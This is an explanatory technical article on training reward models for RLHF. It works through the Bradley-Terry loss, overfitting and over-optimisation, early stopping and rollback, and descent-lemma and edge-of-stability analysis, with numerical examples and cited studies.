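# Early stopping and rollback when training reward models

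## How a reward model is trained, and the ways training goes wrong

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score, which should be higher for answers that people prefer. Developers train it on human comparisons of answers, then use its scores to train a language model. The language model produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a limited number of answers, and the reward model substitutes for their judgment on all later answers.

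Training a reward model takes hundreds or thousands of small adjustments, and more of them do not always improve the model. Early stopping ends training before the planned point because a measured quantity, such as the error on comparisons the model has not trained on, has stopped improving. Rollback returns training to an earlier saved state and continues from there. Much of the published evidence on rollback concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, so applying it to reward models requires some care.

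### One preference pair, step by step

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of one prompt, two answers, and a label showing which answer a person preferred. For example, a prompt might ask how to remove limescale from a kettle. One answer explains how much vinegar to use, the other recommends buying a new kettle, and the annotator picks the first.

The reward model is usually a language model with a new last layer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the standard design, in which the network processes the prompt and answer together, and a small linear layer turns its internal vector at the final token (a word or piece of a word) into a single score. The model scores each answer separately, using the same weights. If the preferred answer's score is a and the other answer's score is b, their difference is d = a − b.

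The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, turns that difference into a probability. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the chance that a judge prefers item i to item j at pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Writing each strength as e raised to the item's score, and dividing top and bottom by the preferred answer's strength, leaves

P(preferred answer wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) = σ(d),

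where σ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is minus the natural logarithm of this probability:

L = −log σ(d) = log(1 + e^(−d)).

Training minimises the average of L over the pairs. This is maximum likelihood estimation, because it looks for the weights that make people's labels most probable.

| Score difference d | Probability σ(d) | Loss | σ(d) − 1 |
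|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | −0.119 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | −0.881 |

Moving the preferred response from a tie to a lead of 2 points lowers the loss by 0.566, while moving it from a tie to a deficit of 2 raises the loss by 1.434, and each further point of deficit adds roughly one more. A few badly misjudged pairs can therefore dominate the average loss.

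The last column of the table appears in the gradient, the list of derivatives that gives, for every weight, how the loss responds to a small change in it. For one pair, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write it as

∇L = (σ(d) − 1) · ∇(a − b).

An update multiplies the gradient by a small number η and subtracts the result from the weights. Because σ(d) − 1 is always negative, this raises the preferred answer's score relative to the other's, and does so more strongly when the model ranks the pair wrongly than when it ranks it correctly.

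Suppose only the last layer learns from the pair with d = −2. An answer's score is w·h + c, where h is the answer's vector, w the layer's weights and c a constant. The update adds η × 0.881 × (h₁ − h₂) to w, where η is the learning rate, h₁ the preferred answer's vector and h₂ the other's. If the two vectors are a distance of 2 apart and η is 0.1, d rises by 0.1 × 0.881 × 2², or 0.352, and the loss falls from 2.127 to about 1.82. If they are only 0.2 apart, d rises by less than 0.004, a hundredth as much, even though the model's initial error was the same.

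Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in whole networks. Among pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient was larger when the two answers' vectors were farther apart. Reasoning pairs, where a right and a wrong answer may differ by one logical error, had the smallest gradients of the categories they compared.

### What the loss leaves open

Adding 5 to every score doesn't change the loss, because (a + 5) − (b + 5) = a − b. The constant c in the last layer cancels in the same way, so it receives no gradient. The model can also add a different constant for each prompt without changing the loss, because both answers in a pair share a prompt.

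A score of 3 therefore means nothing by itself. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons, the estimated reward approaches the true one only up to an additive constant. Developers who need a fixed zero have to set it afterwards. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, by shifting the scores so that human-written demonstrations had an average score of 0 (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The average score can drift up or down for a whole run without any change in how the model ranks answers, so a stopping rule can't use it as evidence of progress.

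Doubling all the scores changes the loss but not the ranking. If the preferred answer scored 2 points higher than the other, it now scores 4 points higher, and that pair's loss falls from 0.127 to 0.018. If it scored 2 points lower, it now scores 4 points lower, and the loss rises from 2.127 to 4.018. The loss therefore measures confidence as well as order, whereas accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred answer scores higher, measures only the order.

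### The training loop

Each update normally uses the average gradient over a minibatch, a small random set of pairs. One pass through all the training pairs is an epoch. The learning rate η sets how far the weights move for a given gradient.

Training settings differ a good deal between papers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, trained all the weights of their reward models for one epoch at a learning rate of 0.00001, with 600 comparisons per update. Their largest dataset had 300,000 comparisons, so training on it took 500 updates. The reward model in *OR Else* (2026) had about a million trainable weights on top of a frozen language model. It was trained on 8,000 pairs for three epochs in minibatches of 8, at a learning rate twenty times higher. That makes 3,000 updates, six times as many as in the first paper's largest run, on a small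 fraction of the data, so the number of updates is a poor guide to how much data a model was trained on.

To test whether a reward model has learned something general, developers hold out a set of preference pairs that they never train on. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, held out 10% of their 100,000 comparisons. The InstructGPT team split its data by user, so that no user had prompts in both the training and held-out sets. A random split would have put prompts very similar to the training prompts in the held-out set, making the model appear to generalize better than it did.

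The training program saves a checkpoint at intervals. The weights are enough to use the model later, but resuming training also requires the position in the data, the current learning rate, and the optimiser's saved state. Both of the runs just described used AdamW, an optimiser that scales each weight's step using running averages of its past gradients. Without those averages, a resumed run would take different steps from the original.

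### Three ways to fail

The most visible failure is instability, in which the loss jumps. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, describes a loss spike as a sharp jump in training loss that breaks an otherwise stable curve. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the pretraining loss once rose from about 0.9 to about 18. Pretraining uses a different loss, so those values don't apply to reward models. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, a reward model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of about 0.693, so an average far above that means the model is confidently wrong about many pairs or very confidently wrong about a few. The InstructGPT team found that training a reward model with 175 billion weights could be unstable, so they used one with 6 billion, which also saved computing power.

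When a reward model overfits, its training loss keeps falling while its held-out results get worse, because the weights have begun to fit accidents of the particular pairs in the training set. These include wrong labels, which are common in preference data. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75% and imitated it by flipping a quarter of their labels. A model that always favoured the correct answer but could not detect which labels had been flipped would minimise its loss by giving that answer 75% confidence each time, for an average loss of 0.562. On such a dataset, training loss can therefore usefully fall from 0.693, the loss from giving both answers even odds, to 0.562. A training loss well below that is a sign that the model has memorised noise.

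Reward models overfit largely because they train on the same data repeatedly. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that performance stalls or declines slightly after the first epoch, while *Command A* (2025) reports "catastrophic collapse". Lambert says that training for a single epoch is the most common practice. Data can also repeat within one epoch. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between 4 and 9 answers per prompt, and a ranking of 9 yields 36 pairs in which each answer appears 8 times. When the team shuffled the pairs from all prompts together, the model overfitted in a single pass. The team prevented this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same update.

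A reward model can also pass every held-out test and still train a language model poorly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that when a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the answers a language model is likely to produce, the language model improves very slowly, however accurately the reward model ranks them. The minimum time needed for a given improvement grows as the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so a variance a thousand times smaller makes that minimum ten times longer. The proof assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, but their experiments with models of up to 8 billion weights were consistent with this result. Held-out loss, unlike accuracy, penalises scores that are too close together, but only on the held-out answers, which may look little like what the language model writes.

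The other route is over-optimisation, and it is the main reason why errors in a reward model matter so much. Training a language model to raise its score is a search for high-scoring answers, and some answers score highly only because the reward model misjudges them. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), summaries first improved under such training and then got worse. Gao and colleagues measured the effect with a large "gold" reward model in the place of human judges. They tracked how far the language model had moved from its starting point by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. With s for its square root, the gold score under best-of-n sampling (draw n answers, keep the one that the reward model scores highest) followed

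R = s(α − βs),

where α and β are fitted constants. The gold score peaks at s = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance.

Lambert rightly distinguishes over-optimisation from overfitting. An overfitted reward model fails on new examples of its own task. In over-optimisation, the language model does get better at scoring well on the reward model, but that score was never quite the right target. Better training on the same pairs cannot remove the problem, and more pairs help only slowly. Aouad and colleagues found that the best attainable gold score grew with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their labels came from a larger reward model rather than from people, so the exact curve may differ in practice.

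### Stopping, selecting and rolling back

A hypothetical run planned for 3,000 updates saves a checkpoint and measures held-out loss every 500 updates. The held-out loss is lowest at update 1,500 and rises slowly after that.

Early stopping with a patience of two, meaning that it tolerates two checks without improvement, would end the run at update 2,500 and skip the last 500 updates. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) used a similar rule, training its reward models until accuracy on the evaluation set stopped rising, which usually took one or two epochs.

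At that point the weights in memory are from update 2,500, but the best ones were from update 1,500. Going back to those earlier weights is called checkpoint selection. It works just as well on a run that wasn't stopped early, because it affects only which weights the developer keeps, not the training itself. Which checkpoint to keep depends on what the developer wants from the model. Lambert cites the developers of Olmo 3, an open language model, who preferred a final checkpoint with stronger mathematics, coding and reasoning over candidates that did best on chat benchmarks.

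Suppose the loss jumps at update 1,700 and does not come back down. Rolling back means reloading the checkpoint from update 1,500, discarding the 200 updates since then, and continuing towards update 3,000. After a loss spike, the K2-Horizon team normally resumed from the latest checkpoint, but in 40 cases they went back to an earlier one.

Rollback works better for a sudden spike than for gradual overfitting. If an overfitting model goes back to update 1,500 and trains on the same pairs with the same settings, it will most likely overfit again, so it makes more sense to keep the good checkpoint and stop. Even after a spike, rollback does not remove the cause. At one point in the K2-Horizon run, the spike kept returning through more than forty restarts from the same checkpoint, and training got past it only when the engineers went back 500 steps further.

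## When full-batch gradient descent lowers the loss at every step

An engineer who rolls back after a loss spike treats the rise as a fault. Smaller rises are harder to judge. The simplest rule, undoing every rise, makes sense only if a healthy run lowers the loss at every step. Full-batch gradient descent is the cleanest test of this because each update uses the average gradient over all the training pairs. Without the random rises that minibatches cause, a rise can only come from the length of the step.

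### The descent lemma

An update moves the weights in a straight line against the gradient, and curvature measures how fast the slope of the loss changes along that line. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, gives the curvature in every direction. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the largest curvature in any direction.

Suppose the curvature never exceeds β. Let g be the gradient at weights w, and follow the loss along the path w − sg as s grows from 0 to η, the step size (another name for the learning rate). At the start the slope along this path is −‖g‖², where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. The slope can increase by at most β‖g‖² per unit of s, so at any later point it is at most −‖g‖² + sβ‖g‖². Integrating from 0 to η gives the descent lemma:

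L(w − ηg) ≤ L(w) − η(1 − βη/2)‖g‖².

If η is below 2/β, the bracket is positive and the update lowers the loss unless the gradient is zero. The guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/β, where it equals ‖g‖²/(2β).

The lemma assumes the worst curvature at every point of the step. Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, gives an exact version, with β replaced by r, an average of the curvature along the step that gives more weight to its beginning:

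L(w − ηg) − L(w) = −η(1 − rη/2)‖g‖².

The loss rises exactly when r is greater than 2/η. Since β is only an upper bound on r, a step size η greater than 2/β may still lower the loss.

### A reward model with fixed features

Finding β is easy if the developer freezes the language model and trains only the final linear layer. Each answer then has a fixed vector, and the score difference for a pair is w·x, where x is the preferred answer's vector minus the other's. The average Bradley-Terry loss over n pairs is

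L(w) = (1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−w·xᵢ)).

This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting two-way outcomes, with feature differences as inputs. Labels are normally +1 and −1, but Crawshaw and Liu (2026) point out in *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* that flipping the signs of both an input and its label leaves the loss unchanged, so every label can be +1. Preference pairs already have this form because the rejected answer's features are always subtracted from the preferred answer's. Theorems about logistic regression without an intercept therefore apply directly.

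The Hessian is the average of σ(dᵢ)(1 − σ(dᵢ)) xᵢxᵢᵀ, where dᵢ is the pair's score difference and xᵢxᵢᵀ, its outer product, is the matrix of products of the entries of xᵢ. The factor σ(1 − σ) is at most 1/4, which it reaches when the two answers tie. Therefore

β = ¼ × the largest eigenvalue of (1/n) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ,

as Meng, Orvieto and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression with Non-Separable Data and Large Step Sizes*, also find. A quicker estimate is a quarter of the average squared length of the feature differences, which is never smaller than β. If the two vectors in every pair are 2 apart, β is at most 1 and any step size below 2 is safe. If they are 0.2 apart, any step size below 200 is safe. In a mixed dataset the widely separated pairs largely set the limit, and a step that is safe for them barely moves the close ones.

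### Four pairs and two step sizes

*Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Loss* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset equivalent to four preference pairs, two with the feature difference (1, 0.2) and two with (−2, 0.2). The largest eigenvalue of the mean outer product of these differences is about 2.50, so β is about 0.626 and the descent lemma guarantees that the loss falls at every step for step sizes below about 3.2.

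Training starts from w = (0, 0), where every pair ties and the loss is 0.693. The gradient there is (0.25, −0.1). A step of size 4 moves the weights to (−1, 0.4), which gives the first kind of pair a score difference of −0.92 and the second kind 2.08. Their losses are 1.255 and 0.118, for an average of 0.687. The loss has fallen slightly even though the step was longer than the lemma allows, so the lemma's condition is sufficient but not necessary for a decrease.

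A step of size 8 moves the weights twice as far, to (−2, 0.8). The score differences become −1.84 and 4.16, and the average loss rises to 1.00. Continuing both runs gives these losses:

| Updates | Step size 4 | Step size 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 2.43 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 1.95 |
| 8 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| 12 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
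| 16 | 0.31 | 0.16 |

With the larger step, the loss more than triples in three updates and keeps jumping until the fifteenth. After that it falls steadily, and by the sixteenth update it is half that of the smoother run.

Raising the first weight lowers the loss on pairs with a 1 in that position and raises it on pairs with a −2, so large steps make the weight oscillate. Raising the second weight lowers the loss on both kinds of pair. Every update increases the second weight, and the increase is larger when the model ranks more pairs incorrectly. After 16 updates, the second weight is about 9.2 in the run with the larger step and 4.6 in the other.

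### When a linear layer can fit every pair

These four pairs are linearly separable, meaning that some choice of weights scores the preferred answer higher in every pair. The margin γ is the largest lead that a single weight vector of length 1 can give to every preferred answer at once, with the feature differences scaled so that the longest has length 1. Here γ is about 0.0995.

For separable data scaled in this way, Wu and colleagues proved that gradient descent drives the loss toward zero with any constant step size η. The loss may oscillate at first, but once it has fallen to 1/η or below, it never rises again. If η exceeds the number of pairs, reaching that level takes at most on the order of η updates. After t further updates, the loss is at most of order 1/(ηt), ignoring logarithmic factors.

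A low loss keeps gradient descent stable because it limits the sharpness. For each pair, σ(1 − σ) is at most 1 − σ, which is at most −log σ, the pair's loss. If feature differences are no longer than 1, the sharpness therefore cannot exceed the average loss. At a loss of 1/η, the sharpness is at most half of 2/η, the level at which a rise in the loss becomes possible. In the unscaled example, the longest difference has a squared length of 4.04, so with a step size of 8 the theorem guarantees steady descent only below a loss of about 0.031. The run in the table began descending steadily much earlier, after a last rise from 0.20 to 0.23.

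A larger step size lengthens the oscillating phase but speeds up everything after it. To balance the two, Wu and colleagues set the step size in proportion to T, the total number of updates, which gives a final loss of order 1/T², up to logarithms. They also proved that on a two-pair dataset, gradient descent with a constant step size can't do better than order 1/T if the loss never rises. The four-pair example is a rescaled copy of that dataset. Reducing the loss a hundredfold takes about ten times as many updates at the 1/T² rate, compared with a hundred times as many at the 1/T rate.

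These rates apply to long runs. The 1/T² guarantee applies only when T is at least 120/γ² times the number of pairs, or tens of thousands of updates in this example. Reward models may train for only 500 or 3,000 updates. A larger step can help much sooner, as in the table, where it was already ahead after eight updates, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

Newer proofs limit the length of the oscillating phase more tightly. For two-dimensional data such as these four pairs, Crawshaw and Liu showed that beyond a certain step size the phase's maximum length no longer depends on the step size. To keep missing the low-loss region, the weights must jump across it, and each jump also moves them forward along the separating direction by an amount proportional to the distance already covered, so that distance grows exponentially. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize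 Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, extended the analysis to any number of dimensions and found a limit that grows as a power of log η. For a margin of 0.1 and data that vary in a hundred independent directions, their formula gives an exponent above 200, so at any realistic step size the older limit, proportional to η, is smaller.

Gong and Li also describe a case in which the loss never rises at any step size. If the margin is at least 1/√2, no two feature differences are more than 90 degrees apart, so an update that helps one pair cannot hurt another. The four-pair example oscillates because the feature differences for its two kinds of pairs point in nearly opposite directions.

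### When the labels conflict

Human preference data usually contain labels that no linear layer can fit all at once. If two annotators disagree about the same two answers, the training set contains both the feature difference x and its negative −x, and any weights that fit one label better will fit the other worse. The loss then has a minimum at finite weights, and gradient descent with very large steps can keep overshooting it indefinitely.

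Suppose 100 people compare the same two answers, 75 prefer the first, and the answers' vectors are 1 apart. As with the flipped labels described earlier, the loss is lowest, at 0.562, when the model gives the first answer a 75% chance. The curvature is 0.25 at the start, so the descent lemma allows step sizes below 8. At the minimum, the curvature is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and the corresponding limit, 2 divided by the curvature, is about 10.7. Near the minimum, each update multiplies the remaining error by 1 minus the step size times the curvature, so the error grows if the step size is above 10.7.

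With a step size of 10, gradient descent raises the loss from 0.693 to 0.704 on the first update and then converges to the minimum. With a step size of 12, the loss also rises on the first update, to 0.80, but the run never converges and ends up alternating between predictions of 60% and 90%, with losses of 0.61 and 0.66. The first rise is similar in both runs, so it takes the later losses to tell which one converges.

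Convergence is less predictable when the pairs differ. Meng and colleagues showed that in one dimension, gradient descent always converges if the step size is at most half the limit at the minimum. For step sizes between half the limit and the full limit, they could construct datasets on which it cycles instead. In higher dimensions, they found such datasets for every fraction of the limit. These datasets rely on a few very large outliers, so *Gradient Descent on Logistic Regression* (Meng, Goujaud and colleagues, 2025) tested whether giving all the examples equal length would remove the cycles. Equal length removes them in one dimension, but not in general. On one artificial dataset with 5,000 dimensions, training settled into a cycle of 13 updates at a step size slightly under half the limit.

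Such datasets are probably rare. The 2024 experiments used two real, non-separable datasets and 1,024 random starting points for each step size. Runs with step sizes below the limit appeared to converge. Above the limit, gradient descent first alternated between two points, then followed longer cycles, and eventually became chaotic.

Developers can also create a finite minimum by penalising large weights. Wu, Marion and Bartlett (2025) studied this case on separable data in *Large Stepsizes Accelerate Gradient Descent for Regularized Logistic Regression*. With a penalty of strength λ, the number of updates grows as 1/λ^(2/3) if the step is large and well chosen, while on their hardest example a run whose objective never rises needs roughly 1/λ updates. Allowing temporary rises therefore still saves updates, but the step size has an upper limit, unlike in the unpenalised case.

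### Deep networks at the edge of stability

Most developers train the whole network. The vectors h then change during training, and the score difference d is no longer a linear function of the weights. For one pair the Hessian becomes

σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) ∇d∇dᵀ − (1 − σ(d)) ∇²d,

where ∇d, the gradient of the score difference, has taken the place of x, and ∇²d is the matrix of second derivatives of d. Both change as the network learns, so there is no convenient β to compute before training starts.

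In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained a range of networks with full-batch gradient descent. They found that the sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, then stays there or slightly above. From that point the loss goes up and down over short stretches but keeps falling over longer ones. They named this regime the edge of stability.

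On a loss with constant curvature, training would diverge at this point. If the curvature is 2.2/η, each update multiplies the distance from the minimum by −1.2, so the weights jump back and forth across the minimum and land 20% farther away each time. The networks' weights also began to swing with growing size. In a run with a step size of 0.01, the sharpness crossed 200 and the swings grew until the loss spiked about 215 updates later, after which the loss began falling again.

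Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues (2024), in *Stepping on the Edge*, explain the recovery with a simple model from earlier work. Let u be the displacement of the weights along the sharpest direction and S the sharpness. Each update changes them as follows:

u → (1 − ηS)u

S → S + η(A − Bu²),

where A is the tendency of training to increase sharpness and B is the strength of an opposing effect. While S is below 2/η, u shrinks and A pushes the sharpness up. Once S passes 2/η, u grows with every swing until Bu² outweighs A and the sharpness falls again. The swings that raise the loss are therefore also what keeps the sharpness under control.

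This model describes the behaviour near the edge, but not why training gets there. Litman's exact formula offers a reason. Adding it up over K updates gives

Σ ‖step‖² (2/η − r) = 2(L₀ − L_K),

where L₀ and L_K are the first and last losses. The Bradley-Terry loss cannot go below zero, so for a reward model that starts with every pair tied, the right-hand side can never exceed 1.39. If the weights keep moving, the squared steps on the left add up without limit, and the average curvature along the steps, weighted by their squared lengths, can't stay below 2/η by any fixed amount. The argument depends on the weights continuing to move. A run that settles quickly can finish well short of the edge.

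Gan (2026), in *Product-Stability*, proves that training can converge from just beyond the edge in a model with two weights, where the score difference is their product. This resembles a reward model with one trainable feature and one trainable weight on it. The proof requires a small enough step size, a starting point near a minimum, and a condition on the derivatives of the loss there:

3(L‴)² > L″L⁗.

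For a Bradley-Terry loss with conflicting labels, the left side of the condition minus the right is 2s²(1 − 3s), where s is the curvature with respect to the score difference. Since s is at most 1/4, the condition always holds. The loss first alternates between two levels, as it did with the 75-to-25 labels at a step size of 12. With a fixed feature it would alternate forever, but here the alternation also reduces the sum of the squared weights, and with it the sharpness, until the sharpness is just below 2/η and the run converges.

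A reward model may not stay at the edge, or even reach it. Cohen and colleagues found that with cross-entropy losses, which include the Bradley-Terry loss, sharpness usually falls late in training because the factor σ(1 − σ) shrinks as the network's predictions become more confident. On noisy preferences, that would probably happen only as the model began to memorise wrong labels. In *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained image classifiers for 200,000 updates at step sizes from 0.0000001 to 1. The sharpness followed the 2/η rule only at high step sizes, and at the lowest it ended below its starting value. With minibatches, the sharpness of the full loss stays below 2/η, according to *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026). Most of these experiments used image classifiers, and they do not establish how soon a reward model that starts from a trained language model would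 reach the edge, particularly in a single epoch with an optimiser such as AdamW.

### The cost of rejecting every increase

If a rule ends training at the first rise in loss, the four-pair run with a step size of 8 stops at its starting point, where every pair is tied and the loss is 0.693. Continuing for 16 updates would have lowered the loss to 0.16. Reloading the previous weights and trying again doesn't help, because full-batch gradient descent would make the same update and raise the loss by the same amount.

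The rule therefore has to change something, and the obvious choice is the step size. Shortening a step until it no longer raises the loss is a form of line search, a standard optimisation technique. It suits a linear layer well, since Roulet and colleagues found it effective on linear models. The 1/T lower bound does not apply to it, because that bound assumes a constant step size. Wu and colleagues cite methods that lengthen the step as the loss falls and converge quickly without ever raising the loss.

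When Roulet and colleagues tried line search with full batches on several deep networks, however, it was sometimes ahead early on but then stalled, and a well-tuned constant step size overtook it. The step size chosen by line search fell about a thousandfold while the sharpness kept growing. In their model, if every step is short enough to prevent a rise in the loss, the swings that would hold the sharpness down die out, so the sharpness grows and the next step has to be shorter still. A method that aimed for the edge of stability worked better, and in full-batch training it could beat even tuned constant step sizes.

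Cohen and colleagues estimated how many updates it would take to train without reaching the edge of stability. In one image classifier, the sharpness climbed from 6.3 to 2,227.6 when they trained with extremely small steps. Staying below the threshold throughout would therefore require a step size under 0.0009 and at least 16,622 updates. With a step size of 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 updates, about one-fiftieth as many. They also tried setting each step size to 1 divided by the current sharpness, which lowered the loss every time but did much worse than a fixed step size that often raised it. Reducing the step size partway through training kept the sharpness below the threshold only temporarily, since it climbed again to the new threshold.

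Checking every update would also take a lot of compute. With the 300,000 comparisons in Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset, each check would require scoring as many pairs as an entire epoch of training. A lower training loss is not always worth the extra compute, since a reward model can start to overfit long before the loss reaches its minimum.

A strict rule makes sense for a developer who trains only the final layer, on full batches, with a step size below 2/β. Under these conditions, the descent lemma rules out any rise in the loss beyond rounding error, so a larger rise means that the code has a mistake or the data has changed.

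## Why minibatch training loss rises and falls

Developers nearly always train reward models on minibatches, so successive readings of the training loss come from different pairs. Unlike in full-batch training, the loss can therefore rise because the next minibatch is harder, even if the last update improved the model. It can also rise because the update made the model worse, and a single loss value isn't enough to tell which happened.

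### When the next minibatch is harder

Suppose the loss varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.5, about what noisy labels produce. In the earlier example with a quarter of the labels flipped, a model at the minimum has a loss of 0.288 on a pair with a correct label and 1.386 on a pair with a wrong one, which gives a standard deviation of 0.476.

If the loss on a single pair has a standard deviation of 0.5, the average loss over a minibatch of B independent pairs has a standard deviation of 0.5/√B, which is 0.0625 for 64 pairs. The difference between two successive minibatch losses includes the noise from both, so its standard deviation is √2 × 0.0625 = 0.088. If each update lowers the expected loss by 0.0005, the noise in that difference is about 177 times the improvement, and the second loss is higher than the first 49.8% of the time. A rule that undid every update after which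 the minibatch loss rose would therefore discard almost half the updates in a healthy run.

Averaging the readings in blocks makes the trend visible. Between one block of k readings and the next, the true gain is 0.0005k, while the noise shrinks to 0.088/√k. With blocks of 50, the gain is 0.025 and the noise 0.0125, so it takes about a hundred updates to see a steady improvement at two standard deviations. The noise also depends on batch size. The standard deviation of the difference between successive readings would be 0.029 with the 600 comparisons per update that Aouad and colleagues used, and 0.25 with minibatches of 8.

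These figures are calculated as if the pairs in a minibatch were independent. When all the pairs from one prompt go into the same update, as they did for InstructGPT, they aren't independent, because pairs from one ranking share answers and an annotator. Such a minibatch carries less information than the same number of unrelated pairs, and its average loss fluctuates more than the square-root rule predicts.

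Scoring the same pairs before and after an update removes most of this noise, because a hard pair is hard both times. The pairs should not be the ones that produced the update, since the optimiser computed that step to lower the loss on them. A separate set gives a less biased comparison, but scoring it takes extra compute.

### When the update makes the model worse

Minibatches also affect the weights. Let g be the gradient of the full training loss and ĝ the gradient of one minibatch. If the program draws pairs at random, ĝ is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over all possible minibatches. Let σ² (here a variance, not the sigmoid) be the average squared distance between a single pair's gradient and g. For a minibatch of B independent pairs, the average squared error of ĝ is σ²/B.

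If the curvature of the full loss never exceeds β, any step of size η along −ĝ satisfies

L(w − ηĝ) ≤ L(w) − η g·ĝ + (βη²/2)‖ĝ‖².

Now average over the possible minibatches, writing E for that average. The product g·ĝ averages to ‖g‖², because the errors cancel. The squared length ‖ĝ‖² averages to ‖g‖² + σ²/B, because squared errors do not cancel. This gives the noisy version of the descent lemma:

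E[L(w − ηĝ)] ≤ L(w) − η(1 − βη/2)‖g‖² + βη²σ²/(2B).

The middle term is the decrease that the full-batch lemma guarantees, and the last is a penalty for noise. For η below 2/β, the decrease outweighs the penalty only if

‖g‖² > βησ² / (B(2 − βη)).

Early in training, the gradient g is usually large enough for the inequality to rule out an average rise in loss. As the model approaches a minimum, g shrinks but the penalty does not, so eventually the inequality no longer rules out a rise. The loss may still fall on average, because β is the worst-case curvature and most directions have less curvature.

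In the earlier example with 75-to-25 labels, β is 0.25, the gradient is the model's predicted probability minus 0.75, and σ² is 0.1875 at any weights. With a step size of 1 and minibatches of 64, the first update from a tie has a guaranteed average decrease of 0.055 and a penalty of 0.0004. The condition fails once the gradient's magnitude falls below about 0.020, when the prediction has reached 73%. From there the weights wander around the minimum, which raises the average loss by only about 0.001. Sampling makes successive readings differ by more than 0.08, so almost all the movement in this log would be measurement noise.

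A smaller step size η reduces the gain roughly in proportion to η and the penalty in proportion to η², so training is slower but gets closer to the minimum. In the example, a step size of 0.1 guarantees that the loss falls on average until the prediction reaches 74.4%. Minibatches of 640 at the original step size extend the guarantee about as far without changing the guaranteed gain per update, but each update uses ten times as many comparisons.

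The value of a larger batch depends on the gradient noise scale, φ = σ²/‖g‖². Choosing the best η for each batch size turns the noisy descent inequality into a guaranteed average decrease of

(‖g‖²/2β) × B/(B + φ).

A step on a batch of φ pairs makes half as much progress as a step on an infinitely large batch, and returns diminish quickly beyond that size. With a batch of B pairs, progress per pair is proportional to 1/(B + φ). *COPUS* (Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same curve to choose batch sizes for language-model pretraining. In the example, φ is 3 at the start and about 470 when the prediction reaches 73%, so a batch that is wastefully large at first can later be too small.

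Pretraining teams act on this by increasing the batch size during training. Sakip and colleagues describe a run of OLMo, an open language model, that repeatedly doubled the batch size, from roughly 2 million tokens to 16 million. In one of their own tests, their system, which let the batch grow, reached a given loss in under 2 minutes, while a model with 3 billion weights and a fixed batch of about 4 million tokens took 47 minutes. They caution that φ is only a proxy. Converting it to a batch size requires a calibration factor that varies between models and stages of training.

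The penalty persists in a reward model because labels conflict. If a linear layer can fit every pair, each pair's gradient shrinks along with its loss, so σ² goes to zero and the penalty disappears. When annotators disagree, the gradients of conflicting pairs still point in opposite directions at the minimum. They cancel in the full gradient, but not in a minibatch that contains more of one label than the other.

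### Each minibatch has its own curvature

The noisy inequality uses the curvature of the full loss, but a minibatch's loss differs from the full loss in curvature as well as gradient. Suppose a linear layer trains on two pairs whose feature differences have length 1 and are at right angles, and it gives both answers in each pair the same score. Each pair's loss has a curvature of 0.25 along its own feature difference and none along the other's. Averaging the two losses halves the curvature in each direction, so the sharpness of the full loss is 0.125. But a step on a minibatch of one pair moves the weights along that pair's feature difference, where the minibatch's loss has a curvature of 0.25.

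Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, capture this with a quantity they call batch sharpness:

batch sharpness = E[ĝᵀĤĝ] / E[‖ĝ‖²],

where Ĥ is the Hessian of the minibatch loss. It is the curvature of each minibatch's loss along its own gradient, averaged with more weight on minibatches that have large gradients. If every minibatch loss has constant curvature, a step lowers the loss on its own minibatch, on average, exactly when batch sharpness is below 2/η. That says little about the other pairs. For the run as a whole, they proved that once batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by a small margin, the average squared minibatch gradient starts to grow exponentially, even if the full-batch sharpness is below 2/η.

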